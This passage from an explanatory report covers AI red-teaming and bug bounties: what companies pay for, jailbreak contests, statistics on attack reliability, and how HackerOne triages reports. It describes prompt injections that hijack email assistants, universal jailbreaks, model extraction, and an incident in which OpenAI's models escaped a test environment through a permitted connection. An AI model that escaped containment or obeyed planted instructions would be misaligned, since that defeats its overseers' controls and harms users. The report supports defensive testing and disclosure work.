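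Testers can meet most legitimate needs without giving a model open internet access. They can provide copies of software libraries and documentation, or allow connections only to a short list of addresses. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other tests and is now building them into its simulated networks. It will also require staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. This seems the right rule, but even restricted access can be unsafe. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models escaped through a restricted route it had provided for software. Testers therefore need to check whether a model could escape through each permitted connection, and someone has to be able to cut the connection during the test.

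Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, told Semafor that testers who follow every existing best practice would probably still need new ones. Irregular promised to propose some in a white paper, and OpenAI said it would contribute. The paper does not appear to have been published by early December. Lahav published an 11,000-word essay in August, but Bloomberg notes that it left out the technical details of what had gone wrong. Other testing firms need those details to check whether their own environments have the same fault.

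## What AI bug bounties accept and pay for

A company pays a red-teaming firm for its time even if the firm finds nothing, but a bug bounty pays outside researchers only for the kinds of flaws the company has said it will accept. Anyone who tests without a contract should therefore read the list of accepted flaws first. A researcher who spends a month on an excluded flaw will earn nothing, and the safe harbour may not cover the work either.

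### What 264 companies say they accept

The fullest evidence on these lists comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Piao, Li and Woods at the University of Edinburgh. They used market research company Gartner's lists of nine kinds of AI product, such as chatbots, coding assistants and data-science platforms, and identified 264 companies after merging duplicates. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on three bounty platforms and through search engines.

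Ninety-six of the companies studied, or 36%, had no apparent way to report a flaw. Another 8% gave only an email address or similar contact, 16% had a policy without rewards, and 40% ran a bounty. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. Companies that develop models did better, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a reporting channel. Data-science platforms did worst, with 68% lacking a channel.

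The next table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded particular flaws. Model extraction means using a model's answers to copy it or learn its secrets. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

| Flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
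| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are based on small numbers of companies. The 90% for model extraction means nine of the ten companies that mention it, not 90% of the industry. If one of the eight companies that exclude jailbreaks accepted them instead, the share accepting them would rise from 27% to 36%. The paper also gives the figure for hallucinations as both 14% and 17%, but only 14% matches its own count.

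The order of the flaws makes sense and is more reliable than the exact figures. Companies accept an AI flaw more readily when it breaks a familiar security property than when the harm lies in what the model writes. They also want to protect their own property. Google said it was interested in model extraction because a model's architecture and weights can be sensitive intellectual property.

Only 33 of the bounty programmes published what they would pay for an AI flaw. Twenty used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most severe conventional flaw.

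Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three groups:

- **Proactive (46 companies).** These state which AI flaws they want. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage reports and explain their rules. Twenty-nine, including Amazon and Apple, mostly add AI products or flaws to an existing list. The other eight send AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel.
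- **Silent (115 companies).** These accept reports but say nothing about AI. Some would probably still act on one. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection, although its policy never mentions such flaws.
- **Restrictive (103 companies).** This group consists of the 96 companies with no channel and seven that refuse AI reports, such as Tripadvisor.

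The name "restrictive" is a little unfair to the 96, because a start-up without a security page may not have written one yet, whereas Tripadvisor considered AI flaws and excluded them. For a researcher with a flaw to report, though, the result is much the same.

The researchers read policies but not the replies hackers received, so their figures show only what companies promise. They could not see the scope of private programmes. Their data ends in August 2025, and the market has changed since. For example, they put OpenAI among the eight companies with an unpaid side channel, but OpenAI has paid for some safety flaws since March 2026.

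### Whether the lists match the harm

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving 47 of the companies, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, yet only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems.

Part of this gap exists because the database depends on news coverage and public submissions. Journalists notice a chatbot that insults people, but they rarely hear about a data leak that a company fixes quietly. The true share of harmful content among AI failures is therefore probably below 41%, though it would have to be far lower to be close to 5%.

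Academic security research tends to focus on the same kinds of flaws as the bounties. More than half of the papers the team examined covered attacks on the model itself, such as misleading inputs, poisoned training data and model theft. That result was almost guaranteed because the papers came from four security conferences, and researchers who study discrimination by AI systems mostly publish elsewhere.

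Companies were slow to update their policies. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay seems to have been shorter for prompt injection, though one of the dates behind that claim looks wrong. The paper says the software company Asana accepted reports of prompt injection in 2020 (March on one page, June on another), but the term came into use only in 2022.

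### What OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft pay for

OpenAI and Anthropic each run several programmes, and a report that earns thousands of dollars in one may be ineligible in the next.

| Programme | Pays for | Excludes | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, Codex, its API and other services | Jailbreaks | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses |
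| OpenAI safety | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, ways around account controls | Jailbreaks, except in private campaigns | $7,500 |
| OpenAI biology (private) | Universal jailbreaks that defeat its biosafety challenge | Other subjects | $50,000 |
| Anthropic security | Vulnerabilities in its systems | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | Depends on the finding |
| Anthropic model safety | Universal jailbreaks of its filters | Narrow jailbreaks | $25,000 in a 2025 campaign |
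| Anthropic cyber jailbreaks | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 that help with hacking | Other subjects | Depends on the finding |

Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as a technique that reliably gets a model to break its rules, whatever the request. Most jailbreaks work only for certain questions.

OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. For agents, OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injections that make a victim's assistant do something harmful or reveal private information. It also accepts reports of agents that carry out forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, and of answers that reveal proprietary information about how its models reason. Other flaws may earn a reward if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. OpenAI's staff can move reports between the safety and security programmes, which should help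 finders who submit to the wrong one.

A dangerous flaw can fall outside all of these categories. For example, if ChatGPT gives bad medical advice to people who write in broken English, the harm may be serious, but no outsider has attacked anything, and fixing it may take months of retraining. OpenAI could pay for a report of the flaw at its discretion, but the finder cannot know beforehand whether it will.

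The rules of conduct are fairly similar. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that testers in the safety programme must use their own test accounts as the victims and may not put real accounts at risk. Anthropic requires participants in its security programme to register with a HackerOne email address and mark their activity with their HackerOne name. This lets its staff distinguish testers from criminals, much as special credentials do in a contracted test. Reports without enough detail to reproduce the flaw earn no payment.

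Google and Microsoft have both widened their bounties to cover AI. Google opened a separate AI programme in October 2025 with a top reward of $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, and Microsoft offered up to $30,000 that year for flaws in its Copilot assistants. According to Piao and colleagues, Microsoft revised its AI rules more often than any other company in their sample, and publishes a table that grades the severity of AI flaws. Google assesses both impact and probability when it sets rewards. It has a separate channel for reports of abuse, which it describes as often inherent in a product's features, and it does not pay for ordinary jailbreaks.

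### OpenAI's new prices

In October 2026 the security company Parameter found a way to read other people's ChatGPT conversations. The victim only had to open a link to a shared chat for the attacker to read chats the victim had never shared and act from the victim's account. Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) describes how Parameter tested the attack on its own accounts and reported it on 18 October. OpenAI raised the flaw to its higher severity rating three days later, blocked the attack on 26 October and paid $5,000. The software developer Simon Willison thought this might be low for a flaw that could have affected so many people.

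The fault was in a component for typing mathematical formulas, so it was an ordinary web vulnerability in an AI product. OpenAI pays the most for this kind of flaw.

On 2 November OpenAI raised its bug bounty rewards. The midpoint of the reward range for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). A critical flaw in a main product can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The maximum for an exceptional critical flaw stays at $100,000, which OpenAI had earlier raised from $20,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*.

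The bonuses account for the larger figures in the headlines. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains that OpenAI multiplies the base reward by 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and by 1.15 for a high-quality report, and adds a bonus for loyal participants. OpenAI's example of a maximum payout is $171,925, from which the top loyalty multiplier works out at 1.15 as well:

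$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

OpenAI's other example uses the same multipliers. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that a flaw that lets someone take over a ChatGPT account with one click would have earned $6,500 before and would now earn $51,577. That is the $30,000 maximum with every bonus applied. A newcomer who finds the same flaw in an older feature and writes an excellent report would get at most $34,500, which is over five times the old reward but a third less than the advertised sum.

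OpenAI also promised to pay the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. Parameter only reported its flaw on 18 October, so its payment must fall within that period, and it should receive more if the new range for its flaw is higher. The promise is decent, because hackers would otherwise have received less for reporting promptly.

### Private contests for jailbreaks

Developers pay for some jailbreaks, mostly through programmes that people have to apply for. In August 2024 Anthropic invited hackers to test an unreleased safety system and offered them up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk field such as chemical or biological weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), the company accepted only repeatable flaws that consistently produced a variety of bad outputs.

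Anthropic reported in 2025 that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype of its filters, and that none had found a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The prototype also refused many harmless requests, so the result is weaker evidence about the version that customers later used. A second invitation-only campaign tested Anthropic's updated filters until May 2025, when a continuing programme for released models replaced it.

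In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its contest on biological risk into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI did not announce whether anyone had won the earlier prize, so outsiders can't tell whether it raised the reward because nobody had claimed it or for another reason, such as attracting stronger applicants. The secrecy has a purpose, since a working jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous to publish, but OpenAI could say how many people won without revealing their methods.

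Anthropic's newest programme pays for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It opened in July 2026, when Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model with stronger protections. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, explains that the government had banned the model because of a jailbreak. The ban made it hard for Anthropic to treat jailbreaks as a minor content problem.

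### Why most jailbreaks earn nothing

When OpenAI launched its first bounty in 2023, its main reason for excluding model safety issues was that they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to the programme's rules, which TechTarget quotes. Google has argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. OpenAI's safety bounty also rejects jailbreaks that produce only rude language or facts that a search engine would find.

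Other companies give different reasons. Piao and colleagues collected the reasons companies gave for excluding AI flaws of any kind. Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five mentioned reports that nobody could reproduce, four considered the risk low, and only two argued they could not patch the flaw.

Researchers object that this underrates what a jailbreak can do. *El lado del mal* argues that anyone with access to a vulnerable model can use it as capable help in wrongdoing, which matters much more now that models can find bugs and write complex exploits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that jailbreaks are so hard to fix.

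The developers' weakest argument is the one about the user's own session. It holds when someone coaxes a chatbot into swearing at him, but not when the answer helps him attack a hospital, because the harm then falls on people outside the conversation. Piao and colleagues offer a better defence by comparing AI models with spell-checkers, which nobody expects to stop correcting the grammar of an abusive letter. But a spell-checker adds very little to the abuse, while a model may give its user an ability he didn't have.

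Money is a stronger reason for excluding jailbreaks, although companies seldom say so. If a developer paid for every jailbreak, one hacker could take a story that works, change its setting and characters fifty times, and claim fifty rewards for the same weakness. A reward for universal jailbreaks avoids this because it pays for a technique rather than a particular wording. But it leaves no reward for jailbreaks of middling importance, such as one that reliably produces advice on stalking a former partner.

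A severity scale could let companies pay for jailbreak reports too. Anthropic published a draft scale in July 2026 and hopes it will help developers and governments describe the risk of a jailbreak in the same terms. The scale measures how much ability the jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a tool, and how easily others could discover it (Quartz, 2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on the scale, so it may spread beyond Anthropic.

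The first measure compares the jailbreak with what attackers can already do. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic would count a technique as severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or saves an attacker substantial expertise, time or resources. This seems the right test, but it means a jailbreak loses value as other models improve. If a company takes three months to assess a report, it may conclude that the same help is now widely available. Hackers should insist that the company judge severity as of the day they reported the jailbreak.

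### How often an attack has to work

OpenAI's safety bounty pays for a report of a hijacked agent only if the attack can be reproduced at least 50% of the time. Suppose the researcher from the earlier injection test plants an instruction in an email to her own test account. She asks the assistant to summarise her inbox in 20 fresh sessions, and it obeys the planted instruction in 14 of them, or 70%.

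Her observed success rate is 70%, but 20 attempts are few, and she may have been lucky. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that fit her result. For a share *p* of successes in *n* attempts, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. It includes values below 50%, so her trials don't quite settle whether the attack meets the threshold. One more success would have been enough, since the interval for 15 out of 20 starts at 53%.

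The lower end of the interval rises above 50% when *n* is greater than 0.96/(*p* − 0.5)². At an observed rate of 70%, this takes about 25 attempts. If she runs 30 and 21 succeed, the interval is 52% to 83%. The number of attempts needed grows quickly as the rate approaches 50%, to about 97 at a rate of 60% and 385 at 55%.

However, she can't choose her observed rate. If the attack's true success rate is 70%, 30 attempts give her only a 59% chance of getting the 21 successes she needs. With 50 attempts, she has about an 86% chance of getting the required 32. Fifty is therefore a sensible number to plan for, and a short script can run them in an afternoon if the programme permits automation.

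OpenAI's announcement doesn't require this much evidence. It specifies no number of attempts or confidence level, so 14 successes out of 20 meets the rule as written. The extra trials still protect the researcher, because OpenAI's staff will run the attack themselves. If the attack's true success rate is 55% and they try it ten times, they have about a one-in-four chance of seeing fewer than five successes. In that case, a record of 385 attempts would be much harder to dismiss than a record of 20.

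A tester should fix the number of attempts before she starts, report all of them, and use a new session for each, so that one success can't influence the next attempt. If she runs five batches of 20 and reports only the best, her result proves very little. She should also record the dates and the model version.

The threshold itself is harder to defend. It spares OpenAI's staff from chasing flukes, but an attack doesn't need to work half the time to be useful. An attacker who sends a malicious email to 1,000 people whose assistants obey it one time in ten can expect to hijack about 100 assistants. OpenAI would do better to ask for a reliable estimate of the success rate, even if it is low, and take that rate into account when setting the payment.

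### What a finder earns

The maximum rewards are a poor guide to what hackers earn. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's first bounty, which opened in April 2023, paid an average of $1,287.50 for the first 14 flaws. Most rewards were between $200 and $300, but one of $6,500 raised the average. By spring 2026 OpenAI had rewarded 417 flaws in the security programme, and the average over the latest three months was $590.95, according to Quinn. The first two rewards in the new safety programme averaged $500.

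These averages predate the November increase, which should raise them, though nobody has yet published how much hackers earn under the new prices. The averages also exclude hackers who found nothing. A hacker who spends 20 hours on a flaw and receives $591 earns about $30 an hour. If only one search in four leads to a paid report, and each takes 20 hours, she earns a little over $7 an hour.

Bounties shift part of the cost of testing onto people who never get paid. For example, hackers spent 3,000 hours attacking Anthropic's prototype. Their failure was valuable to Anthropic because it showed that the filters could withstand a determined attack, but the $15,000 reward was only for success. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, a hired firm would have charged $300,000 for the same work.

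The hackers were not necessarily exploited, since they knew the terms and some hunt for practice, reputation or fun. Parameter is a company, and the publicity from reading strangers' ChatGPT conversations may be worth more to it than $5,000. The objection is stronger for private contests. A developer that selects its testers, binds them to secrecy and relies on their failures as evidence of safety gets much of what a red-teaming firm would provide. It could reasonably pay everyone it accepts a modest fee for a documented effort and keep the large prize for a jailbreak. OpenAI goes a small way towards this by offering smaller, discretionary awards for partial success.

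Higher payouts also attract worse reports. According to Clubic, the open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving a large number of unreliable reports, many of them written with AI. OpenAI hasn't presented its new scheme as a response to that problem, but its 15% bonus for a good report rewards people who check their work. Piao and colleagues found that a few companies now address the use of AI in preparing reports, and that one requires hackers to disclose it.

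Nobody knows how many flaws go unreported, because companies can only count the reports they receive. Unreported flaws may be more common where bounties are low or absent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes pay little or nothing for an attack that hijacks an agent three times in ten, a narrow jailbreak or a hiring model that marks down older applicants. Someone who finds such a flaw can report it through a feedback form for no pay, post it online for attention or keep it to herself. Companies could learn more about these flaws at little cost by paying a small fixed sum for well-documented reports of harmful behaviour, even when they have no fix. They could also publish yearly counts of the reports they receive and hire testers by the hour for subjects that bounty hunters have no reason to investigate.

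## What bounty platforms owe hackers and developers

Companies that run a bounty through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd leave much of the work of receiving, checking and paying for reports to the platform. The platform has to deal fairly with hackers, but it is paid by the companies. Under the terms HackerOne (2026) set for hackers in May, it is not a party to the agreement between a hacker and the company whose product she tests. If the company treats her badly, she may bring a claim only against the company.

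### One report, from submission to publication

Suppose a hacker finds that an email with a hidden instruction hijacks an AI assistant in about three out of ten sessions. The assistant's developer runs its bounty program on HackerOne and pays HackerOne's analysts to check reports. When the hacker submits her report, she also accepts the developer's policy, which overrides HackerOne's disclosure rules wherever the two conflict.

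According to HackerOne's description of its triage service, an analyst checks whether the assistant is in scope and whether someone has already reported the flaw. The analyst then reproduces the attack, writes a summary, rates the severity and sends everything to the developer. Singh and Prins (2026), in *Responsible AI at HackerOne*, explain that AI agents now check submissions for noise, scope and duplicates, and that by default a person must approve any payout or change of scope. They don't promise human approval for rejections, which matter just as much to the hacker.

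The developer makes the final decision on whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* tells the company's engineers to "trust but verify" the platform's checks and to calculate the severity themselves. GitHub pays according to its own assessment even when HackerOne shows a different rating.

The table combines the typical times that HackerOne gives hackers with its rules on appeals and publication.

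| Stage | Who decides | Typical time | What the hacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The developer's policy sets the scope | Immediate acknowledgement | Save a dated copy of the policy |
| Duplicate check and reproduction | Platform analyst, with AI | 2–4 business days | Send more evidence, or ask for mediation |
| Severity | Analyst proposes, developer decides | 4–10 days after validation | Ask for mediation, citing the published standards |
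| Payment | Developer | About two weeks after submission | Ask for mediation if the sum is below the published reward |
| Fix | Developer | None given | Ask for updates |
| Publication | Mostly the developer | 30 days after a request, if the flaw is fixed and nobody objects | Request it |

Under the customer terms of HackerOne (2026), the developer normally pays rewards to the platform in advance. HackerOne usually forwards the money within ten business days once it has both the payment and the hacker's identity and tax details. The hacker appoints HackerOne as her agent, so the developer has settled its debt as soon as HackerOne receives the payment. But the general terms of HackerOne (2024) cap the platform's total liability to a hacker at $1,000. If HackerOne failed to pass on a $30,000 reward, she would have no claim on the developer and, if the cap were applied literally, could recover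 only $1,000 from the platform. A court might refuse to apply the cap to money that HackerOne was holding for her.

### What a hacker can appeal

Hackers who dispute a decision must cooperate with HackerOne's mediation team before seeking other remedies. HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation* gives examples of valid complaints, such as a company that pays less than its published minimum or removes a product from scope after receiving a report about it. HackerOne asks the company to try to resolve the dispute within three business days and can escalate the case if that fails. *Navigating Hacker Mediations*, HackerOne's guide for companies, describes mediators with technical backgrounds who can have a report corrected or recommend that the company reconsider it. Neither guide mentions a power to make the company pay, but HackerOne can choose to compensate the hacker from its own Make It Right Fund.

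Going around the platform may not help. GitLab's support staff, for example, send disputes back to the original HackerOne thread instead of reviewing them.

Newcomers can't appeal at all. HackerOne accepts appeals only within three months of a report's closure, and only from hackers whose "signal", roughly the average reputation points their reports have earned, is above zero. It awards 7 points for a resolved report and none for one it closes as "informative" (useful, but needing no immediate fix), and it deducts 5 for one it considers not applicable. If an analyst wrongly rejects a newcomer's first report, the newcomer can't challenge the decision because it leaves her signal at zero or below. A hacker with one resolved report and one rejected as not applicable has a signal of (7 − 5)/2 = 1. After a second such rejection, it falls to (7 − 10)/3 = −1, and she can't appeal that rejection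 either. HackerOne could solve this by giving every hacker one appeal regardless of signal.

The developer gets firmer but still modest promises. HackerOne promises that qualified people will do the work professionally, but it doesn't guarantee that any report is accurate. If an analyst wrongly rejects a report and an attacker later uses the flaw, the warranty requires HackerOne only to redo or correct the work, and only if the developer complains within 30 days of the mistake. HackerOne's total liability to the developer can't exceed a year's fees. Developers should therefore regularly read a sample of the reports the platform has closed for them.

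### Why AI flaws are harder to check

An analyst who tries the email attack five times has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of seeing it fail every time. For an attack that works one time in ten, the chance is 59%. If every attempt fails, the analyst may close a genuine report as impossible to reproduce. HackerOne suggests that companies promise to assess critical reports within three business days, but in its example that period starts only when the company has enough information to reproduce the flaw. A hacker could wait a long time while she and the company argue about whether she has provided enough. Automated testing would help, because software that made 50 attempts would miss the one-in-ten attack only about 0.5% of the time.

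A model update in the two weeks before the developer reaches a decision can also stop the attack from working, even if nobody meant to fix the flaw. The developer may still have the old version, but the platform's analyst usually doesn't. The fair solution is to run the attack as soon as the report arrives and to judge the report against the version the hacker tested.

Duplicate reports are another problem. In ordinary software, two reports that lead to the same faulty line of code describe the same bug. With jailbreaks, the wording of two prompts may not show whether they exploit the same weakness. Often only the developer can check, by blocking one prompt and trying the other. The second hacker usually can't see the earlier report, so she has to trust the developer's decision.

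Severity scales fit AI flaws poorly because their designers had conventional software in mind. GitLab and many other companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 calculates impact from the loss of confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*), starting with

1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)

If all three losses are zero, the score is zero. A jailbreak that produces a usable recipe for a nerve agent but breaks no security property therefore scores the same as a harmless oddity. The hijacked assistant scores higher because it can reveal or alter the victim's email. However, CVSS has only two levels of attack complexity for recording how reliably the attack works.

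Intigriti, a competitor of HackerOne, admits that no severity scoring system is perfect. HackerOne has its own standards for cases where companies tend to disagree, but companies can opt out of them. A separate scale for jailbreaks, such as Anthropic's draft, would help most with flaws that CVSS scores at zero.

### Who pays the platform

According to The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*, HackerOne's 2023 terms still included a default fee of 20% on top of rewards, but the company has since moved towards subscriptions. The percentage fee gave HackerOne a reason to want generous rewards. Subscriptions give it more reason to avoid annoying the companies that renew them. Its terms also favour paying companies over hackers. HackerOne may close a hacker's account at any time without notice, but it can end a company's paid contract only for a serious breach that the company fails to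 correct within 30 days.

HackerOne tells companies that the best hackers choose programmes with a reputation for fairness. That gives the platform a reason to treat hackers well, but the reason is weaker for beginners than for top hackers, because losing a beginner would not hurt the platform.

HackerOne has some power over companies. It can refuse a programme with unreasonable rules, pause one that nobody looks after, and suspend a company that doesn't fund its rewards. If a company leaves and fails to check its remaining reports within 30 days, HackerOne may judge them by normal industry practice and pay the hackers. But it has only reserved the right to do these things, so hackers can't require it to act.

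### How a rejected flaw can stay secret

Under HackerOne's default setting, either side can ask to publish a closed report. If the developer has fixed the flaw and doesn't respond to the request, HackerOne publishes the report within 30 days. But it publishes a rejected report only if the developer agrees. So the developer can tell a hacker that her finding is not a vulnerability and still keep the report private.

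Sometimes the developer has a good reason to keep a jailbreak secret, since one that it neither pays for nor knows how to fix may still be dangerous if others use it. But a hacker with no payment and no promise of a fix gets very little in return for her silence. A better rule would require the developer to explain what harm publication would do, and would let the hacker publish if it did not.

Companies can also choose a setting that requires their consent before a report is published, even if the flaw has been fixed. binreaper's *The Disclosure Gap* (2026) points out that a company can then keep a report private by ignoring the request. As a last resort, HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* allow the hacker to publish if the company has not answered a formal request for 180 days and she has followed up at least every 30 days, unless the company's policy forbids it. The 2019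 version, which binreaper quotes, also allowed this when a company was unwilling to give a timetable. Under the current wording, a company could probably block publication with a one-line refusal. Even so, binreaper considers HackerOne's rules the best of the four platforms compared.

### Whether reports train the platform's own AI

HackerOne sells tests in which AI agents attack a customer's systems. When it launched one such service, hackers asked whether it had trained the agents on their reports. SC Media reports that Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, denied training generative models on hackers' submissions or customers' confidential data, either internally or through other companies. Singh and Prins go further and promise that HackerOne does not use this data to improve its own models or its suppliers' models.

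HackerOne's contracts are less restrictive than its public promises. Its general terms of July 2024, which the customer terms of May 2026 still incorporate, allow it to use confidential information "to train AI models" if no unauthorised person sees the information. HackerOne's *Customer Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms and Conditions* (2026) rule out training generative AI on a customer's data without consent, but allow HackerOne to train other kinds of machine learning on it, which could include software that sorts reports. The hackers' terms have no equivalent clause and give HackerOne a permanent licence to use their reports in developing its products. HackerOne may well be keeping its public promises, and nothing published shows otherwise, but hackers would be safer with the same promises in their contracts.

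A platform can also use a report without training on it. The CyberSec Guru explains that training changes the model itself, whereas HackerOne includes the report in a model's input for a particular task. HackerOne uses Amazon Web Services and Anthropic for this and requires them to keep no data. Anthropic also runs bounties on HackerOne and competes with other AI developers, so its model could process a report about a rival's chatbot before the rival's engineers have read it. The ban on keeping data makes misuse unlikely, but before choosing a platform, an AI developer should ask whether a competitor's model will process reports about its products.

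A hacker who invents a new technique may earn one bounty for it, even though automated agents could later apply it to thousands of systems. No scheme yet pays the inventor for this wider use, but Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, has suggested that the platform might one day do so, according to The CyberSec Guru.

### Selling flaws to someone other than the developer

0DIN, a bounty programme backed by Mozilla, buys flaws in other companies' AI systems. CybersecTools lists rewards starting at $500 for simple tricks that get past a model's refusal, rising to $2,500 for a bypass that works across several models and $15,000 for severe flaws, such as those that expose one customer's data to another. 0DIN checks each submission and pays before publication. It turns some confirmed findings into test prompts and sells them as part of a scanner or a data feed, which companies can use to check their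 own AI products.

This arrangement rewards narrow jailbreaks that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly exclude from their bounties. It also suits flaws that affect several developers, none of which may want to pay for a shared problem. Deployers also benefit, since a bank could learn that its chatbot is vulnerable to a known attack and add a filter without waiting for the model's developer.

Until the developer fixes a purchased flaw, a test prompt for it is a working attack, and any customer who receives the prompt could leak or misuse it. Such prompts are probably also worth most before the fix, so the platform selling them has a commercial reason not to hurry. CybersecTools' listing gives no deadline for telling the developer. The Zero Day Initiative, which has bought flaws in conventional software since 2005, normally gives the vendor 120 days before it publishes. Before selling a flaw to 0DIN,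 a hacker should ask when the developer will hear of it and whether paying customers will hear first.

HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research covers findings reported to the company that adopted it, so a hacker who reports only to 0DIN may not be protected. She may also lose money, since GitHub, for example, pays nothing for a flaw that the hacker has already disclosed to a third party.

### The flood of AI-generated reports

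Anyone can now ask a chatbot to write a vulnerability report, and many people submit the result without checking that the flaw exists. HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, according to The CyberSec Guru. Roughly 35,000 were invalid. The valid share, about a quarter, had stayed fairly stable, so valid reports grew about as fast as invalid ones. Companies increased the rate at which they fixed flaws by only 19%. The figures come from HackerOne, which sells automated triage, but the software project curl has had a similar experience.

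Before curl ended its bounty in January 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried several milder remedies. According to LWN, he asked people to declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Shaming them in public helped a little. When the project stopped paying, it moved its security reports to GitHub. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) called that move a mistake and announced a return to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

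The junk then disappeared, but the number of reports kept rising. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of Stenberg's April account, says that about 15–16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities and that nearly all showed signs of AI assistance. By late May the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison's *26th May 2026* (2026). The team accepted no security reports from 1 July to 3 August. By then Stenberg was mainly complaining about credible reports that took a long time to read, although Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026) presents the break as a fight against AI junk.

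Asked why quality had improved, Stenberg credited the tooling rather than the end of the rewards, replying under the name bagder that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In an informal poll, maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox and dozens of other projects reported the same trend, which supports his explanation. Ending the rewards may still have discouraged some people who were guessing for money, but too much changed at curl at once to tell how many.

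GitHub kept paying but shifted its money towards hackers with a track record. It first urged hackers to provide a working demonstration of each flaw. Then, on 27 July, GitHub (2026) lowered its public rewards and opened a permanent invitation-only programme. A critical flaw now earns $10,000 in the public programme, down from a range of $20,000 to over $30,000, as The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports. Members of the private programme still get at least $30,000 for one. A hacker can qualify with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Someone who qualifies with four medium flaws earns $8,000 for them, while a member would have earned $30,000.

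Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, writes that HackerOne's analysts now give priority to hackers with a strong signal, and accepts that everyone else waits longer. She considers this fair only if hackers can see their signal, rebuild it, and keep it when a report is closed unfairly. HackerOne can hardly meet that last condition while it refuses appeals from hackers with a signal of zero.

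Sprague also reports that hackers earned more than $47 million on the platform in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier. If submissions grew as fast throughout that period as they did in March, the average submission earned almost 30% less.

### Whom each remedy shuts out

| Remedy | How it reduces junk | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposit | Guessing costs money | Hackers with little money or no easy way to send it abroad |
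| Reputation limit | Unproven accounts can send few reports or none | Newcomers, and experts who report only once |
| Private programme | The company chooses whom to invite | People without a record or the right contacts |
| Automated triage | Software rejects weak reports cheaply | Finders of unusual flaws that the software misreads |
| No rewards | Nobody can profit from guessing | People who can't afford to work for nothing |

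A deposit that hackers lose when a report is rejected lowers what a guesser can expect to earn. Suppose each of his reports has a 2% chance of winning GitHub's lowest public reward, $250. Without a deposit, he can expect to earn $5 per report, and sending one takes little effort. With a $10 deposit, he would expect to lose $4.80 per report (0.02 × $250 − 0.98 × $10). A careful hacker who is right half the time would still expect to make $120. But $10 is a lot of money in some countries, and a platform that kept the lost deposits would profit from rejecting reports, so it should give them to charity.

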